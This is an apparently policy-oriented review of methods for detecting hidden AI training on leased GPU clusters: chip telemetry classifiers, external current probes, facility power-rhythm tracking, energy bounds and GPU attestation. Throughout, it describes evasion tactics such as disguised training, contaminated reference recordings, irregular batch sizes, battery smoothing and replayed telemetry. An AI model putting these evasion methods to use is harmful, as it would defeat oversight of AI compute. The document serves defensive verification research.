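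The experiments consisted of 1,404 runs totalling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, rendering and mining. The training runs included 421 with attempts to disguise the training as something else. The runs covered nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the H100, H200 and B200. For each 30-second window of readings, a program calculated 166 statistics, such as how much the power varied and how regularly it repeated. A random forest of 400 trees then used these statistics to classify the window as training or not.

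The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It recognised 98.90 per cent of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others. These figures must include disguised runs, because the 1,396 runs behind them are nearly the whole collection, although the paper introduces them as results for undisguised work. On undisguised runs alone, the classifier made no errors if it had been trained on data from the same GPU models.

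The classifier also worked well on new hardware. When trained on eight GPU models, it scored at least 99.4 per cent on the ninth, which largely solves the problem that Gangwal and colleagues had with new processors. Variety in the training data was essential, because classifiers trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50 per cent on data centre chips. However, the ninth GPU ran many of the same programs as the other eight, so this test provides little evidence about how the classifier would handle unfamiliar software.

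The choice of inference workloads is a more serious limitation. Rahman and Tajdari ran language-model inference 264 times, but they say they did not test multi-user serving, which is the workload the tenant in the running example declares. A server that combines requests from thousands of users keeps its chips busier and steadier than a test program with one user, so the false-alarm rate for a real chatbot could be well above 3 per cent. The experiments also used at most eight GPUs in a single server, while the example cluster has 4,000 servers.

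### Five rounds of attack and defence

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier against cheating in rounds. In each round, they wrote disguises for training runs that targeted the classifier's current weaknesses, measured how often it still recognised training, and retrained it on the new examples. This produced 20 families of disguise. After retraining, the classifier recognised training under every disguise it had examples of. In a harder test, they left one family out of the training data to see whether the classifier could recognise training disguised that way from what it had learned about the other families.

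| Round | Type of disguise | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining on other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altered utilisation | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Reduced memory use, imitation of other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training mixed with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined disguises on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Disguises across several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
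| 5 | Disguises based on knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The classifier averaged 95.2 per cent on unseen families in the first four rounds. But a cheater can choose its disguise, so the weakest result matters more than the average. The weakest result in those rounds was for training at low utilisation, which the classifier recognised only 59 per cent of the time. This disguise reduces how much training the tenant can do. If the chips in the example trained at a quarter of their usual speed, the hidden run would shrink from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

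The results for several GPUs are the most relevant to large training runs and also the best. Rahman and Tajdari attribute them to the constant communication between chips, which is hard to hide. They say the classifier learned to recognise traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in the same server. But none of the nine readings measures that traffic, so the classifier can only have picked up its indirect effects, for example on power. The four multi-GPU families form two pairs of close variants, so when the researchers left one family out, the other variant in its pair remained in the training data. The 99.6 per cent figure may therefore be too optimistic for a completely new disguise. All the disguises used PyTorch, a standard AI software library, and a tenant with its own low-level GPU code might hide training better.

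### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari expect the defender to keep the advantage because the backward pass makes training use roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same text. A cheater can spread the energy use over time or train less, but it cannot update the weights without the backward pass.

The monitor does not measure how many tokens a chip processes. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second on the one-trillion-parameter model. It can train on about 67 tokens per second or read about 200 tokens per second of users' prompts. Both workloads use the same number of operations per second and should draw similar power. To use the factor of three, the verifier would need the token count, which would normally come from the tenant.

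In an appendix to their paper, Rahman and Tajdari measured the arithmetic intensity of 286 non-training configurations on an H100. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it loads from memory. In 101 of the configurations, or 35 per cent, it fell within the range for training. Reading prompts matched training almost exactly, while writing answers was clearly different. They conclude that a classifier has to use changes in the readings over time. The version they recommend for practical use separates training from inference without using absolute power levels.

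The energy argument is stronger as an estimate of the cost of disguising training. In the third round, the researchers mixed training with 2 to 20 times as much inference. If the batches are the same size, the heaviest mixture leaves 3/23 of the compute, or 13 per cent, for training. The example lease could then hold a hidden run of only 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Completing a full run in 90 days would take 7.7 times as many chips, which would rent for about $1.5 billion. Rahman and Tajdari call such dilution uneconomic at frontier scale.

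That is true for a tenant that runs the inference only as camouflage. A company with a popular chatbot has to run the inference anyway, and its users pay for it. If it had enough user requests, it could hide training among them at little extra cost. Very few companies would need 245,000 H100s to serve their users, but those few are also the most likely to train frontier models. Even a run of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which needs only the 32,000 chips, exceeds the EU's threshold.

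### When the attacker knows the classifier

In the fifth round, the attacker could examine the classifier and design disguises around its exact rules. Rahman and Tajdari call this "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its software. The best disguises evaded the existing classifier 94 per cent of the time.

How likely an attacker is to know the classifier depends on who is checking whom. A cloud provider can keep its classifier private, so a tenant would have to steal it or learn about it slowly by trial and error. Rival states would be unlikely to accept a secret classifier, because the other side's software could report false violations or collect commercial secrets. An agreement between them would therefore give the attacker the classifier. Even a private classifier may resemble a public one, and Rahman and Tajdari have published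 theirs so that others can try to defeat it. A classifier that works only while it is secret is a poor basis for a treaty, so treaty verification should assume that the attacker knows it. The same assumption is a sensible precaution elsewhere.

Under that assumption, detection depends heavily on the kind of training. The lowest detection rate after retraining, 43 per cent, is for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. This is a poor result for a contract that forbids all fine-tuning, but it matters less for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because LoRA uses far less compute than that. When the attacker trained all the model's weights, the classifier recognised 87 per cent of the unseen disguises. None of the four multi-GPU families used knowledge of the classifier's rules, so it is not known whether the 99.6 per cent figure would hold against an attacker who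 had read them.

There was only one round of this kind, and Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that more are needed to show whether resistance improves or an informed attacker can always win. However, the verifier has the advantage of being able to keep the readings. Nine readings a second from 32,000 chips come to about 2.2 trillion numbers over 90 days, or 9 terabytes at four bytes each, which is cheap to store. If the verifier later learns of a new disguise, it can retrain the classifier and search the old records, so a cheater would have to fool future classifiers as well as the current one. The verifier could also publish its method but choose at random when each window starts and which chips to examine closely. This would hinder disguises that depend on how the classifier divides up time, but would do less against training spread thinly through inference.

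### From 30-second windows to whole leases

The published error rates apply to single windows, and a 90-day lease contains 259,200 windows per chip. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent, an honest tenant would trigger about 7,900 false alarms per chip and about 250 million across the cluster. A provider would need a rule for the whole lease, such as flagging it when more than a certain share of windows look like training. Rahman and Tajdari give no error rates for such a rule. Nearly all the errors would average out over so many windows if they were independent, but they probably are not. A chatbot that looks like training in one window will probably look like it in the next, and a disguise that hides training in one window will probably keep hiding it.

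Suppose, then, that the error rates for whole leases were the same as for windows, and that 5 of a provider's 1,000 leases hid a training run:

- The classifier would flag 5 × 0.989 ≈ 4.9 of the hidden runs.
- It would also flag 995 × 0.0306 ≈ 30.4 honest leases.
- Of about 35 flags, 4.9 ÷ 35.3 ≈ 14 per cent would be right.

Rahman and Tajdari report that when their classifier labelled a run as training, it was right 97.4 per cent of the time. That figure would be lower among leases declared for something else, because hidden training should be rare there, whereas most of the runs in their study were training. If five cheaters used the low-utilisation disguise, the classifier would catch about three of them, and only 9 per cent of its flags would be right.

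The classifier seems much more useful for choosing which leases to inspect than for deciding which to end. Ending every flagged lease would punish about 30 honest customers to stop five cheaters. If an inspection cost $1 million, checking all 35 leases would cost $35 million, or about $7 million per hidden run, which is modest for leases worth $200 million.

The verifier can also adjust the confidence threshold at which the classifier flags a lease. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator would accept more false alarms to miss fewer runs, while a provider would prefer not to bother its customers. If a higher threshold cut false alarms to 0.1 per cent and still caught nearly all the unreported runs, about five flags in six would be right. Nobody has shown that this is possible with real chatbot traffic.

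### Detailed counters and probes

Nvidia's chips can report much more than nine readings. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a profiling tool that records detailed measurements for each small program that runs on the chip. It addresses a different question from Rahman and Tajdari's. According to its code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, it tests claims about the size of a model running inference. It can check that a cloud company is serving a model at least as large as promised, or that a model does not exceed a size limit even if someone splits its layers to confuse the check. It does not detect training, but it could help a verifier confirm how much computing a declared chatbot needs for each token.

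The profiling also makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long, based on Rahman and Tajdari's overhead figures of 1,200 to 5,300 per cent. To keep the total slowdown of a lease below 1 per cent, the verifier could profile only work that normally takes 16 to 72 seconds per day. The tenant would also notice the slowdown, so a spot check would be reliable only if the tenant had no chance to switch to harmless work.

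Both systems rely on hardware that stops the operator from forging readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) try to do without such hardware in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. Their verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, which comes late if the GPU is busy with other work. One puzzle is a hash search like the one in cryptocurrency mining, another is a chain of calculations that must be done in sequence, and a third is a set of large matrix multiplications, which compete with AI work for the same circuits. On an H100, larger language models delayed answers to the matrix puzzle more than smaller ones did.

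The fourth probe tests memory by requiring the GPU to keep a large block of random data in its own memory. At unpredictable moments, the verifier requests a calculation that depends on this data. If the operator has moved the block to the host computer to make room for a model, the answer takes longer. With a 60-gigabyte block on an H100, this added more than 350 milliseconds. A 72-billion-parameter model left too little room for the block, so the delay was clearly visible.

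Rahman and Tajdari describe this work as a way to detect training, but the experiments ran the probes alongside language models doing inference and did not compare inference with training. A late answer shows that the chip is busy, but a declared chatbot would also keep it busy. The probes would be more useful for chips that an operator has declared idle. The puzzles that run continuously draw extra power and slow other work. The memory test takes up three quarters of the memory on an 80-gigabyte H100, though it barely slows a model that fits in the rest. Monfared and colleagues also leave the rates of false alarms and missed detections for future work. They can use characteristic rounding errors to identify the model of GPU that produced an answer, but not the individual chip, so another GPU of the same model could have supplied it.

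### Reinforcement learning and the training label

Even an accurate classifier would miss much of a reinforcement learning run, because much of the computing is ordinary inference. If the example tenant divided its chips in the same four-to-one ratio as INTELLECT-2, 25,600 would generate text and 6,400 would update weights. A perfect classifier would label 80 per cent of the chips as running inference, although all of them served a single training run.

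Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among their undisguised training runs, so it is unclear how their classifier would label chips that alternate between generating outputs and updating the model. The closest match in their experiments is a family of disguises that mix training with inference, which the classifier recognised 87 per cent of the time when it had no examples of that family. An honest developer doing reinforcement learning would therefore produce much the same trace as one using inference to hide training, and only what each developer had declared would distinguish them.

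A provider might still notice that the generating machines keep receiving new weights. One copy of the example model's weights is 2 terabytes, and a chatbot can run on the same copy for weeks. Frequent reloading would be a reason to ask questions, though a tenant that changed only a small set of added weights would send far less data.

Reinforcement learning also affects how a run's compute is counted under the law. If the tenant spends 10^26 FLOP in the same proportions as INTELLECT-2, only 2 × 10^25 goes to updating weights. Under a rule that counted only the updates, this would be treated as a run one-fifth the size. To count the text generation as well, the regulator would need to know why the tenant generated each batch, which it cannot learn from chip readings.

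*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the traces of training and inference may become harder to tell apart as the two converge, and that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that even perfect classification would not be enough, because models can now perform better by reasoning for longer or making many attempts at a problem, sometimes with as much compute as a small training run. Training compute therefore no longer determines what a model can do, and the paper treats training thresholds as a first filter that needs to be combined with rules for inference.

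In a lease, it would help to replace the question "is this training?" with two narrower ones. The tenant could declare whether its chips will change any model's weights and, separately, whether anyone will use the chips' outputs to train a model. Telemetry provides evidence about the first but not the second, because a company can store its chatbot's answers and train on them months later on other machines, which wouldn't affect the readings from the chips that generated them.

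## Measuring power from outside the chip

An operator that controls its chips' software could defeat Rahman and Tajdari's classifier by replaying a day of readings from real chatbot traffic while the chips train a model. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore give the verifier its own sensor. A chip can't compute without drawing current, and a probe around its power cable measures that current without relying on the operator's hardware or software. The operator can mislead the probe only by changing what the chips do or what else draws power from the same cable.

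Measuring power from outside the chip requires physical access. The verifier has to install the sensor, protect it from tampering and probably keep staff on site. A cloud provider checking a tenant avoids this difficulty because it already controls the power supply. External sensors could help it check bare-metal tenants, who control the software that collects the chip's own readings. The sensors matter most to a regulator or foreign state that distrusts the operator.

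Power readings can provide evidence of what kind of work the chips did, based on how the power rises and falls, and of how much work they did, which has to be estimated from the total energy. Results so far are much more encouraging for identifying the kind of work than for estimating the amount.

### Recognising training from one chip's current

Gargiulo and Kulp put a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that senses changes in current, around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings at about 10 million readings per second. The recordings covered inference and three forms of training on each of 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, as well as 25 other workloads, such as sorting and idling. A random forest first classified each recording as AI work or other work, then classified the AI work as training or inference. It was 97 per cent accurate on models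 that were not in its training data.

The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, when the software changes the weights, a step that inference lacks. The update moves a lot of data through memory but needs little arithmetic, so the current dips briefly. The verifier may not need an expensive instrument to distinguish training from inference, because accuracy was still about 95 per cent at 1/256 of the original sampling rate.

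They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The table shows the ranges of detection rates across the 17 models.

| Disguise | Classifier with no examples of disguises | Classifier with examples of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser update split into small pieces | 100% | 100% |
| Training slowed down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Training mixed with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
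| LoRA mixed with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same LoRA disguise, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

LoRA was also the hardest case for Rahman and Tajdari. In Gargiulo and Kulp's version, the update takes up about 1 per cent of a five-second recording, so it hardly affects statistics calculated over the whole recording. They added a rule to detect the dip itself and set its threshold so that it caused no false alarms on the original recordings. It caused a few when they calibrated it on some recordings and tested it on others.

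The disguises cut training throughput by 28 to 69 per cent on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp give figures. If the same slowdowns applied to the 90-day lease of 32,000 accelerators, a 10^26 FLOP run would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips, and the rent would rise from $200 million to between $280 million and $650 million.

The inference recordings included only the reading of prompts, not the writing of answers, and a classifier can fail on honest work that was missing from its training data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained two classifiers on Gargiulo and Kulp's data and tested them on new recordings from an H200. The one that had learned from disguised training labelled every window of honest prompt reading as training. The other made this mistake only 2.4 per cent of the time, but completely missed a run in which training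 shared the chip with a chatbot. Kimpson's equipment sampled more slowly and filtered the signal differently, which may explain some of the errors. Even so, a verifier would not have known in advance which classifier to trust.

### Modelling only the declared work

Kimpson tests an alternative that Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in 2024. The verifier records the operator's declared work and treats anything that looks different as suspicious. It needs no examples of training to build the detector and does not have to predict how an operator might disguise training. Cheating is also harder, because hidden training has to resemble the declared chatbot's work rather than merely avoid looking like training.

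The detector is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits its data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate each window from the rest. Unusual windows take only a few. Kimpson fitted it to recordings of a chatbot reading prompts, writing answers and standing idle, then set the alarm threshold at the score that 95 per cent of windows in a second set of honest recordings stayed below. The monitor examines the latest five seconds once a second and raises an alarm if it flags three windows out of five.

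Kimpson tried five disguises: alternating training with serving, running both at once, varying the timing of the training steps, padding the work, and lowering the chip's power limit. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of training windows under each. Kimpson also hid bursts of training in a day of recordings, with each burst lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor caught all 188 bursts that the recordings captured in full, with a median delay of 3 seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already active when the burst began, and Kimpson counted these as caught.

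The disguise that was hardest to detect ran training and serving together at full speed. Its lowest score was 0.658, just above the alarm threshold of 0.629. None of the disguises was designed with knowledge of the detector, so an operator that could study the detector might be able to get below the threshold.

An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time when the chip ran ordinary calculations unrelated to AI. The tenant in the example could also set off alarms by changing its chatbot's model without telling the verifier. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to questions but does not establish a violation.

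### Alarms across 32,000 chips

The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce over 1,100 alarms an hour, and the 32,000 chips in the example would produce about 3,600. The alarm rate for a busy chatbot is unknown, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarms in the remaining half-hour of serving, but a test that short can't rule out a rate as high as 6.3 alarms an hour from each chip.

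A verifier could not investigate these alarms individually. It could instead look for alarms that go off on thousands of chips at once, since a large training run occupies many chips for weeks. But chips that serve the same chatbot run the same software, so a routine update could set off false alarms on all of them together.

The volume of data is another obstacle. Kimpson's equipment took about 200,000 readings a second. At two bytes per reading, 32,000 such sensors would produce roughly 100 petabytes in 90 days, so the verifier would have to analyse the readings on site or fit sensors to only some of the chips. Sampling would work only if the verifier could move its sensors without warning, because an operator that could see them would train on the other chips.

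### Contaminated reference recordings

The method depends on honest reference recordings, but the operator controls the chips while the verifier makes those recordings. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, in which the method raises alarms on honest work, from silent failures, in which it misses training without any sign of a problem.

If a declared workload is left out of the recordings used to set up the monitor, the monitor usually raises so many false alarms that the verifier would soon notice and correct the omission. When Kimpson used only recordings of the chatbot writing answers, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time. But when Kimpson added idle recordings to the set used to choose the alarm threshold, and not to the set used to train the detector on normal activity, there were no false alarms to reveal the mistake. The detector still scored idling as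 abnormal, which pushed the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 hidden bursts.

An operator can deliberately cause a silent failure by training during the recording session. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of threshold recordings hid the whole run in which training and serving shared the chip. In the other set, about four minutes of training in an hour of recordings made the detector classify full fine-tuning as normal.

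The verifier can test the monitor by running known training on the chip and checking that the monitor raises an alarm. This would have exposed the mistake with the idle recordings, which left the monitor flagging only 0.17 per cent of undisguised training. The test would have missed the 90 seconds of contamination, because the monitor still flagged over 99 per cent of undisguised training and failed only on disguised training. The test therefore has to include training that closely resembles the declared work.

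Kimpson concludes that the verifier must witness the recordings under conditions that prevent the operator from training. The recordings should also cover several days, because a reference made from about four minutes of one session flagged 29 per cent of honest answer-writing on other days, compared with 11 per cent in the rest of that session. Baker and colleagues suggest making the recordings on the verifier's own hardware, so that the operator could not contaminate them. The recordings would then have to match the behaviour of the operator's machines, and Kimpson did not test whether they would.

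### Finding the training rhythm in a data centre's power

One meter on a building's power supply would be far easier to install than 32,000 sensors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) develops a method for such a meter and tests it on simulated data. It adapts a model that Ko and Zhu built to study how AI training affects electricity grids. In that model, the chips draw about 30 per cent less power while they exchange gradients than while they compute, and this drop recurs about once a second (1 hertz).

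A training run's rhythm drifts because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, and overheating or a congested network can slow a run for anything from seconds to hours. A simple detector that looks for a peak at one frequency can therefore miss runs. In the simulations, such a detector caught 98 per cent of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23 per cent when the frequency typically wandered by 0.4 hertz.

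The researchers therefore use Viterbi tracking, a method for finding the most plausible path through a series of noisy measurements. It works as follows:

1. The meter takes 20 readings a second for five minutes. The program subtracts the average and divides the readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, it calculates how much of the variation in power occurs at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz.
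3. It divides each value by the frame's median and takes the logarithm. The result, L, shows how far a frequency stands out from the others in the same frame.
4. It looks for the path that passes through the most prominent frequencies without jumping around too much.

If the path uses frequency number k_j in frame j, its score over N frames is

V = (1/N) × [Σ L(k_j, j) − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)|].

The second sum deducts one point for each step the path takes to a neighbouring frequency. Suppose the training rhythm moves up by one step and is 7.4 times as strong as the median there. A path that follows it gains ln 7.4 ≈ 2 points and loses 1, so the path follows the rhythm if staying at the old frequency would add less than 1 point. Noise also produces prominent frequencies, but they are scattered, so the path loses points whenever it jumps between them.

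The program finds the highest-scoring of the 23^36 (about 10^49) possible paths without scoring each one. For every frequency in a frame, it keeps only the best path that ends there, then extends those 23 paths into the next frame. This takes about 19,000 comparisons. The program reports training if the best score exceeds a threshold that only 1 per cent of simulated inference traces exceed.

The tracker caught every undisguised run when the typical drift was up to 0.4 hertz, and 96 per cent of them at 1.5 hertz. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averaging, the high and low phases largely cancelled out and detection fell to 32 per cent. An ordinary billing meter would therefore not work, but a suitable instrument would still be simple compared with a probe on every chip.

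### Does a frontier run have a one-second rhythm?

The assumption of a one-second cycle is doubtful for the running example. The hidden run would complete a cycle about every 29 seconds (0.034 hertz), and the tracker doesn't search below 0.3 hertz. Kimpson and colleagues argue that an operator would lose efficiency by using larger batches to lower the cycle frequency below the search band, but this run would already be below it without that change.

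The verifier could extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer frames. Five minutes of readings contain about 300 one-second cycles. Recording 300 cycles of 29 seconds each would take about two and a half hours, a small fraction of a 90-day lease. But nobody has tested the tracker on such slow cycles, where changes in chatbot traffic or cooling might be harder to distinguish from training.

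Legitimate workloads can also make power use rise and fall regularly. A larger set of classifiers labelled each of five simulated examples as training at least 97 per cent of the time, although they either involved no training or calculated gradients without keeping any changes to the model. The examples included inference requests arriving at regular intervals and a chip's power controller switching up and down. A chatbot company that uses separate machines to read prompts, or processes large batches overnight, might trigger similar false alarms.

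The simulated inference is the weakest part of the study. Ko and Zhu based their model of training on published measurements, though they could not compare it with confidential readings from whole facilities. They did not model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own model, which they have not checked against real traces. The reported false-alarm rate of 1 per cent may be very different for an actual chatbot.

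### Hiding the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of changing the training schedule to hide the rhythm, including random pauses and mixing in other work. Only one consistently helped against the tracker. It varied the number of small batches the chips process before each weight update, normally eight, so widely that the cycle no longer had a stable length.

This need not slow the chips, but it makes the training less effective. A very large batch gives only a slightly better estimate of how to change the weights than a moderately large one, so much of the extra computation is wasted. The researchers measured this effect by training a 30-million-parameter model with two forms of the disguise.

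| | Variation with the average batch size unchanged | Variation that also raises the average |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows missed | 73% | 55% |
| Runs caught within a day | 87% | 100%, all within six hours |
| Extra compute for the same result | 93% | 267% |

The disguise that needs less extra compute is therefore also the more effective one. If it needed the same proportion of extra compute at frontier scale, the $200 million run would cost about $390 million. Adjusting the training settings to suit the disguise reduced the extra compute to 81 per cent. Nobody has measured the extra compute on a model with more than 30 million parameters, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

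The tracker can miss most windows and still catch most runs because the verifier accumulates evidence. It first calculates p, the share of honest windows that score at least as high as the one observed. It then multiplies a running total by

e = 1 ÷ (2√p).

A window in the top 1 per cent multiplies the total by 5, and one in the middle multiplies it by about 0.7. The verifier raises an alarm when the total reaches 1,000. If an honest operator's windows behave as assumed, the chance of a false alarm is at most one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches.

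Watching for longer would not catch all the remaining runs. For 25 of the 200 simulated runs with the cheaper disguise, the evidence did not grow on average, so this test would probably not flag them even in 90 days. A deliberate cheater might also be caught less than 87 per cent of the time. The simulations used a random rhythm for each run, but the hardest runs to detect mostly had rhythms between 0.9 and 1.3 hertz. If all the missed runs fell in that range, an operator that chose a rhythm within it would escape about a third of the time.

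An operator could also hide the rhythm of a training run with a battery that charges when the chips pause and discharges when they compute. For a 45-megawatt cluster with a one-second cycle, the battery would need to store only about one kilowatt-hour per cycle, but its electronics would have to handle around 10 megawatts. Some data centres may install such equipment anyway to protect the grid, so its presence would not prove bad faith. The verifier could place a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, since the battery would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries were inside the server racks, this would require many more meters.

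### How much hidden work can an energy reading rule out?

A verifier might try to limit hidden training without having to recognise it, by checking that the chips used no more energy than their declared work required. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how tightly this check could limit hidden work. Their measure, β, is the largest amount of hidden work that the energy reading cannot rule out, as a share of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared number format.

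Suppose that the chips perform C_d declared operations at an average energy of r_d each, and C_h hidden operations at r_h each. They also use some energy, E_0, whatever they compute. The meter records the total:

E = r_d × C_d + r_h × C_h + E_0.

The verifier does not know r_d exactly, only that it lies between a low value and a high one. It can object only if the total exceeds what honest work could have used at the high value, with the highest plausible overhead. A cheater therefore does the declared work as cheaply as possible, keeps the overhead low and spends the difference on hidden work:

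C_h ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × C_d + ΔE_0] ÷ r_h,

where ΔE_0 is the uncertainty in the overhead. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If the declared work takes up a share h of the chips' capacity, and hidden operations run γ times as fast, the hidden work cannot exceed (1 − h) × γ. The bound β is the smaller of the two limits. The energy limit rises with the amount of declared work, which provides more cover, while the time limit falls. The cheater does best where they meet.

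The researchers measured the energy figures on Nvidia A100s. The same 16-bit multiplication used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, mainly because different numbers switch different numbers of transistors. Multiplying by zero is particularly cheap. Hidden 8-bit operations could cost as little as 0.51 picojoules. For their speed, the researchers used Nvidia's published ratings, which give the A100 twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations per second. The overhead varied by 41 watts per chip, which adds 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 10^-12 × 3.12 × 10^14) ≈ 0.26 to the energy limit. Setting the two limits equal gives

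h × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 = 2 × (1 − h).

The solution is h ≈ 0.42, so β = 2 × 0.58 ≈ 1.16. β can exceed 1 because the hidden operations are faster than the declared ones. In the researchers' tests, 8-bit operations ran only 1.25 times as fast as 16-bit ones, and at those speeds β would be 0.91.

The worst case of 1.16 also assumes that the cheater can achieve the lowest energy use for declared work, overhead and hidden work all at once, which may be impossible, so the researchers also built an actual schedule. An honest run did its declared work on numbers that take a lot of energy to process, then idled. A cheating run did the same amount of declared work on numbers that take little energy and filled the spare time with 8-bit operations. The two used almost the same energy, and the cheating run passed the verifier's test with hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true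 limit for this verifier is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

### What the bound means for the lease

At full speed, the 32,000 chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The table applies the A100 results to these chips as a rough guide. Each row except the tested schedule adds a condition to the previous ones.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | Hidden operations on the lease |
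|---|---|---|
| The declared number format is correct | 1.16 | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| Tested schedule under the same condition | at least 0.41 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Clock speed and memory use are known, and the verifier has repeated the declared work to measure its energy | 0.34 | 8.5 × 10^25 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in a real language model | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| The chips were never cold and idle | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

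In the worst case, the energy reading could miss nearly three runs of 10^26 operations. A tenant could not necessarily complete them, because the figure counts 8-bit operations that use very little energy, and frontier developers normally train in 16-bit formats. But if the verifier assumes that hidden work is also 16-bit, β is still 0.66, or 1.6 × 10^26 operations. Even the tested schedule would hide just enough operations for one run, but its hidden operations used close to the least energy per operation that the chip can achieve. Real language-model operations in the same format use about five times as much, so the same energy would support only roughly 2 × 10^25 of them.

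The final figure of 0.059 would rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP but not one above the EU's threshold of 10^25. It also depends on knowing the chips' clock speed, which a power meter cannot supply. Without the clock speed, repeating the declared work helps the verifier little, because voltage and energy per operation both change with it. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of establishing the clock speed is ready for use, though an antenna near the rack might one day detect it. They also assumed, without measuring, that energy use would be nearly the same on the verifier's hardware as on the operator's. The figure for real language-model operations comes from only two versions of a layer from one model.

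All the calculations assume that the declared work took place. An operator that declared chatbot traffic it never served could use that traffic's entire energy allowance for training. The measurements also came from the chips' own energy counters. An external meter would include cooling and power supply losses, which would increase the uncertainty and leave more room for hidden work. The researchers have not extended the bound to a whole data centre, where an operator could choose how to spread declared and hidden work among thousands of chips.

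Power measurements are better for detecting training than for measuring how much of it took place, because the operator can change a chip's energy use more easily than its timing. The operator can halve the energy of an operation by choosing different numbers to multiply. But thousands of chips still pause to exchange gradients during training, and making those pauses harder to detect wastes computation. The rhythm of the pauses in the power trace can therefore reveal a training run even if its total energy use looks normal.

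If the tenant's declaration allows some fine-tuning, the facility tracker would also detect the rhythm of that permitted training. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that determining a run's size would require the energy measurement, which gives only a weak limit. Power monitoring therefore suits a lease that forbids all training better than one that permits it up to a stated number of FLOP.

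## What hardware attestation proves

A verifier can measure power from outside the chip to guard against an operator that forges the chip's own readings. Attestation is meant to guard against the same forgery from inside the hardware. The chip signs a statement of its identity and the firmware and software it started with, using a key that the operator is not supposed to be able to extract.

Cloud companies already use attestation, but mostly so that tenants can confirm, before loading secrets onto a machine, that the provider has not tampered with it. A provider or regulator overseeing a lease would have to send the challenge and check the result itself.

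### One exchange with an Nvidia GPU

Nvidia publishes few details of how its GPUs do this. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, worked out the process for the H100 from patents, talks and the one part of the software whose code is open. An exchange has six steps:

1. **Key.** During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the GPU and issues a certificate for it.
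2. **Start-up.** Permanent code in the chip checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware before running it. The chip also takes measurements, which are hashes of the firmware and security settings. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, it mixes some of these with the burned-in secret to derive a second key, which it uses to sign reports.
3. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before. The signed report has to include this number, so the operator can't pass off an old report as a new one.
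4. **Certificates.** The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the signing key to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, in case someone has tampered with the one on the machine, and asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked.
5. **Report.** The GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurements and the version numbers of its firmware and driver.
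6. **Comparison.** The verifier downloads the approved values for those versions from Nvidia and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means failure.

The last step is necessary because a signature proves only that Nvidia wrote the firmware. An operator could install an old version with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid.

A GPU that passes attestation is a genuine Nvidia chip with approved firmware and the expected security settings. Nvidia's documentation also refers to "driver" measurements, but these don't cover the driver on the host computer. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reported modifying that driver and still passing. According to the reply, the GPU measures only the firmware that the driver loads onto it.

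The verifier also needs an attestation from the server's main processor to cover the driver and operating system. Intel offers a service that checks this attestation together with the GPU's for the H100 and B200 (Intel, 2026). If the processor's measurements cover the whole machine image (the operating system, driver and startup programs), the verifier can confirm that the tenant started an image it had approved.

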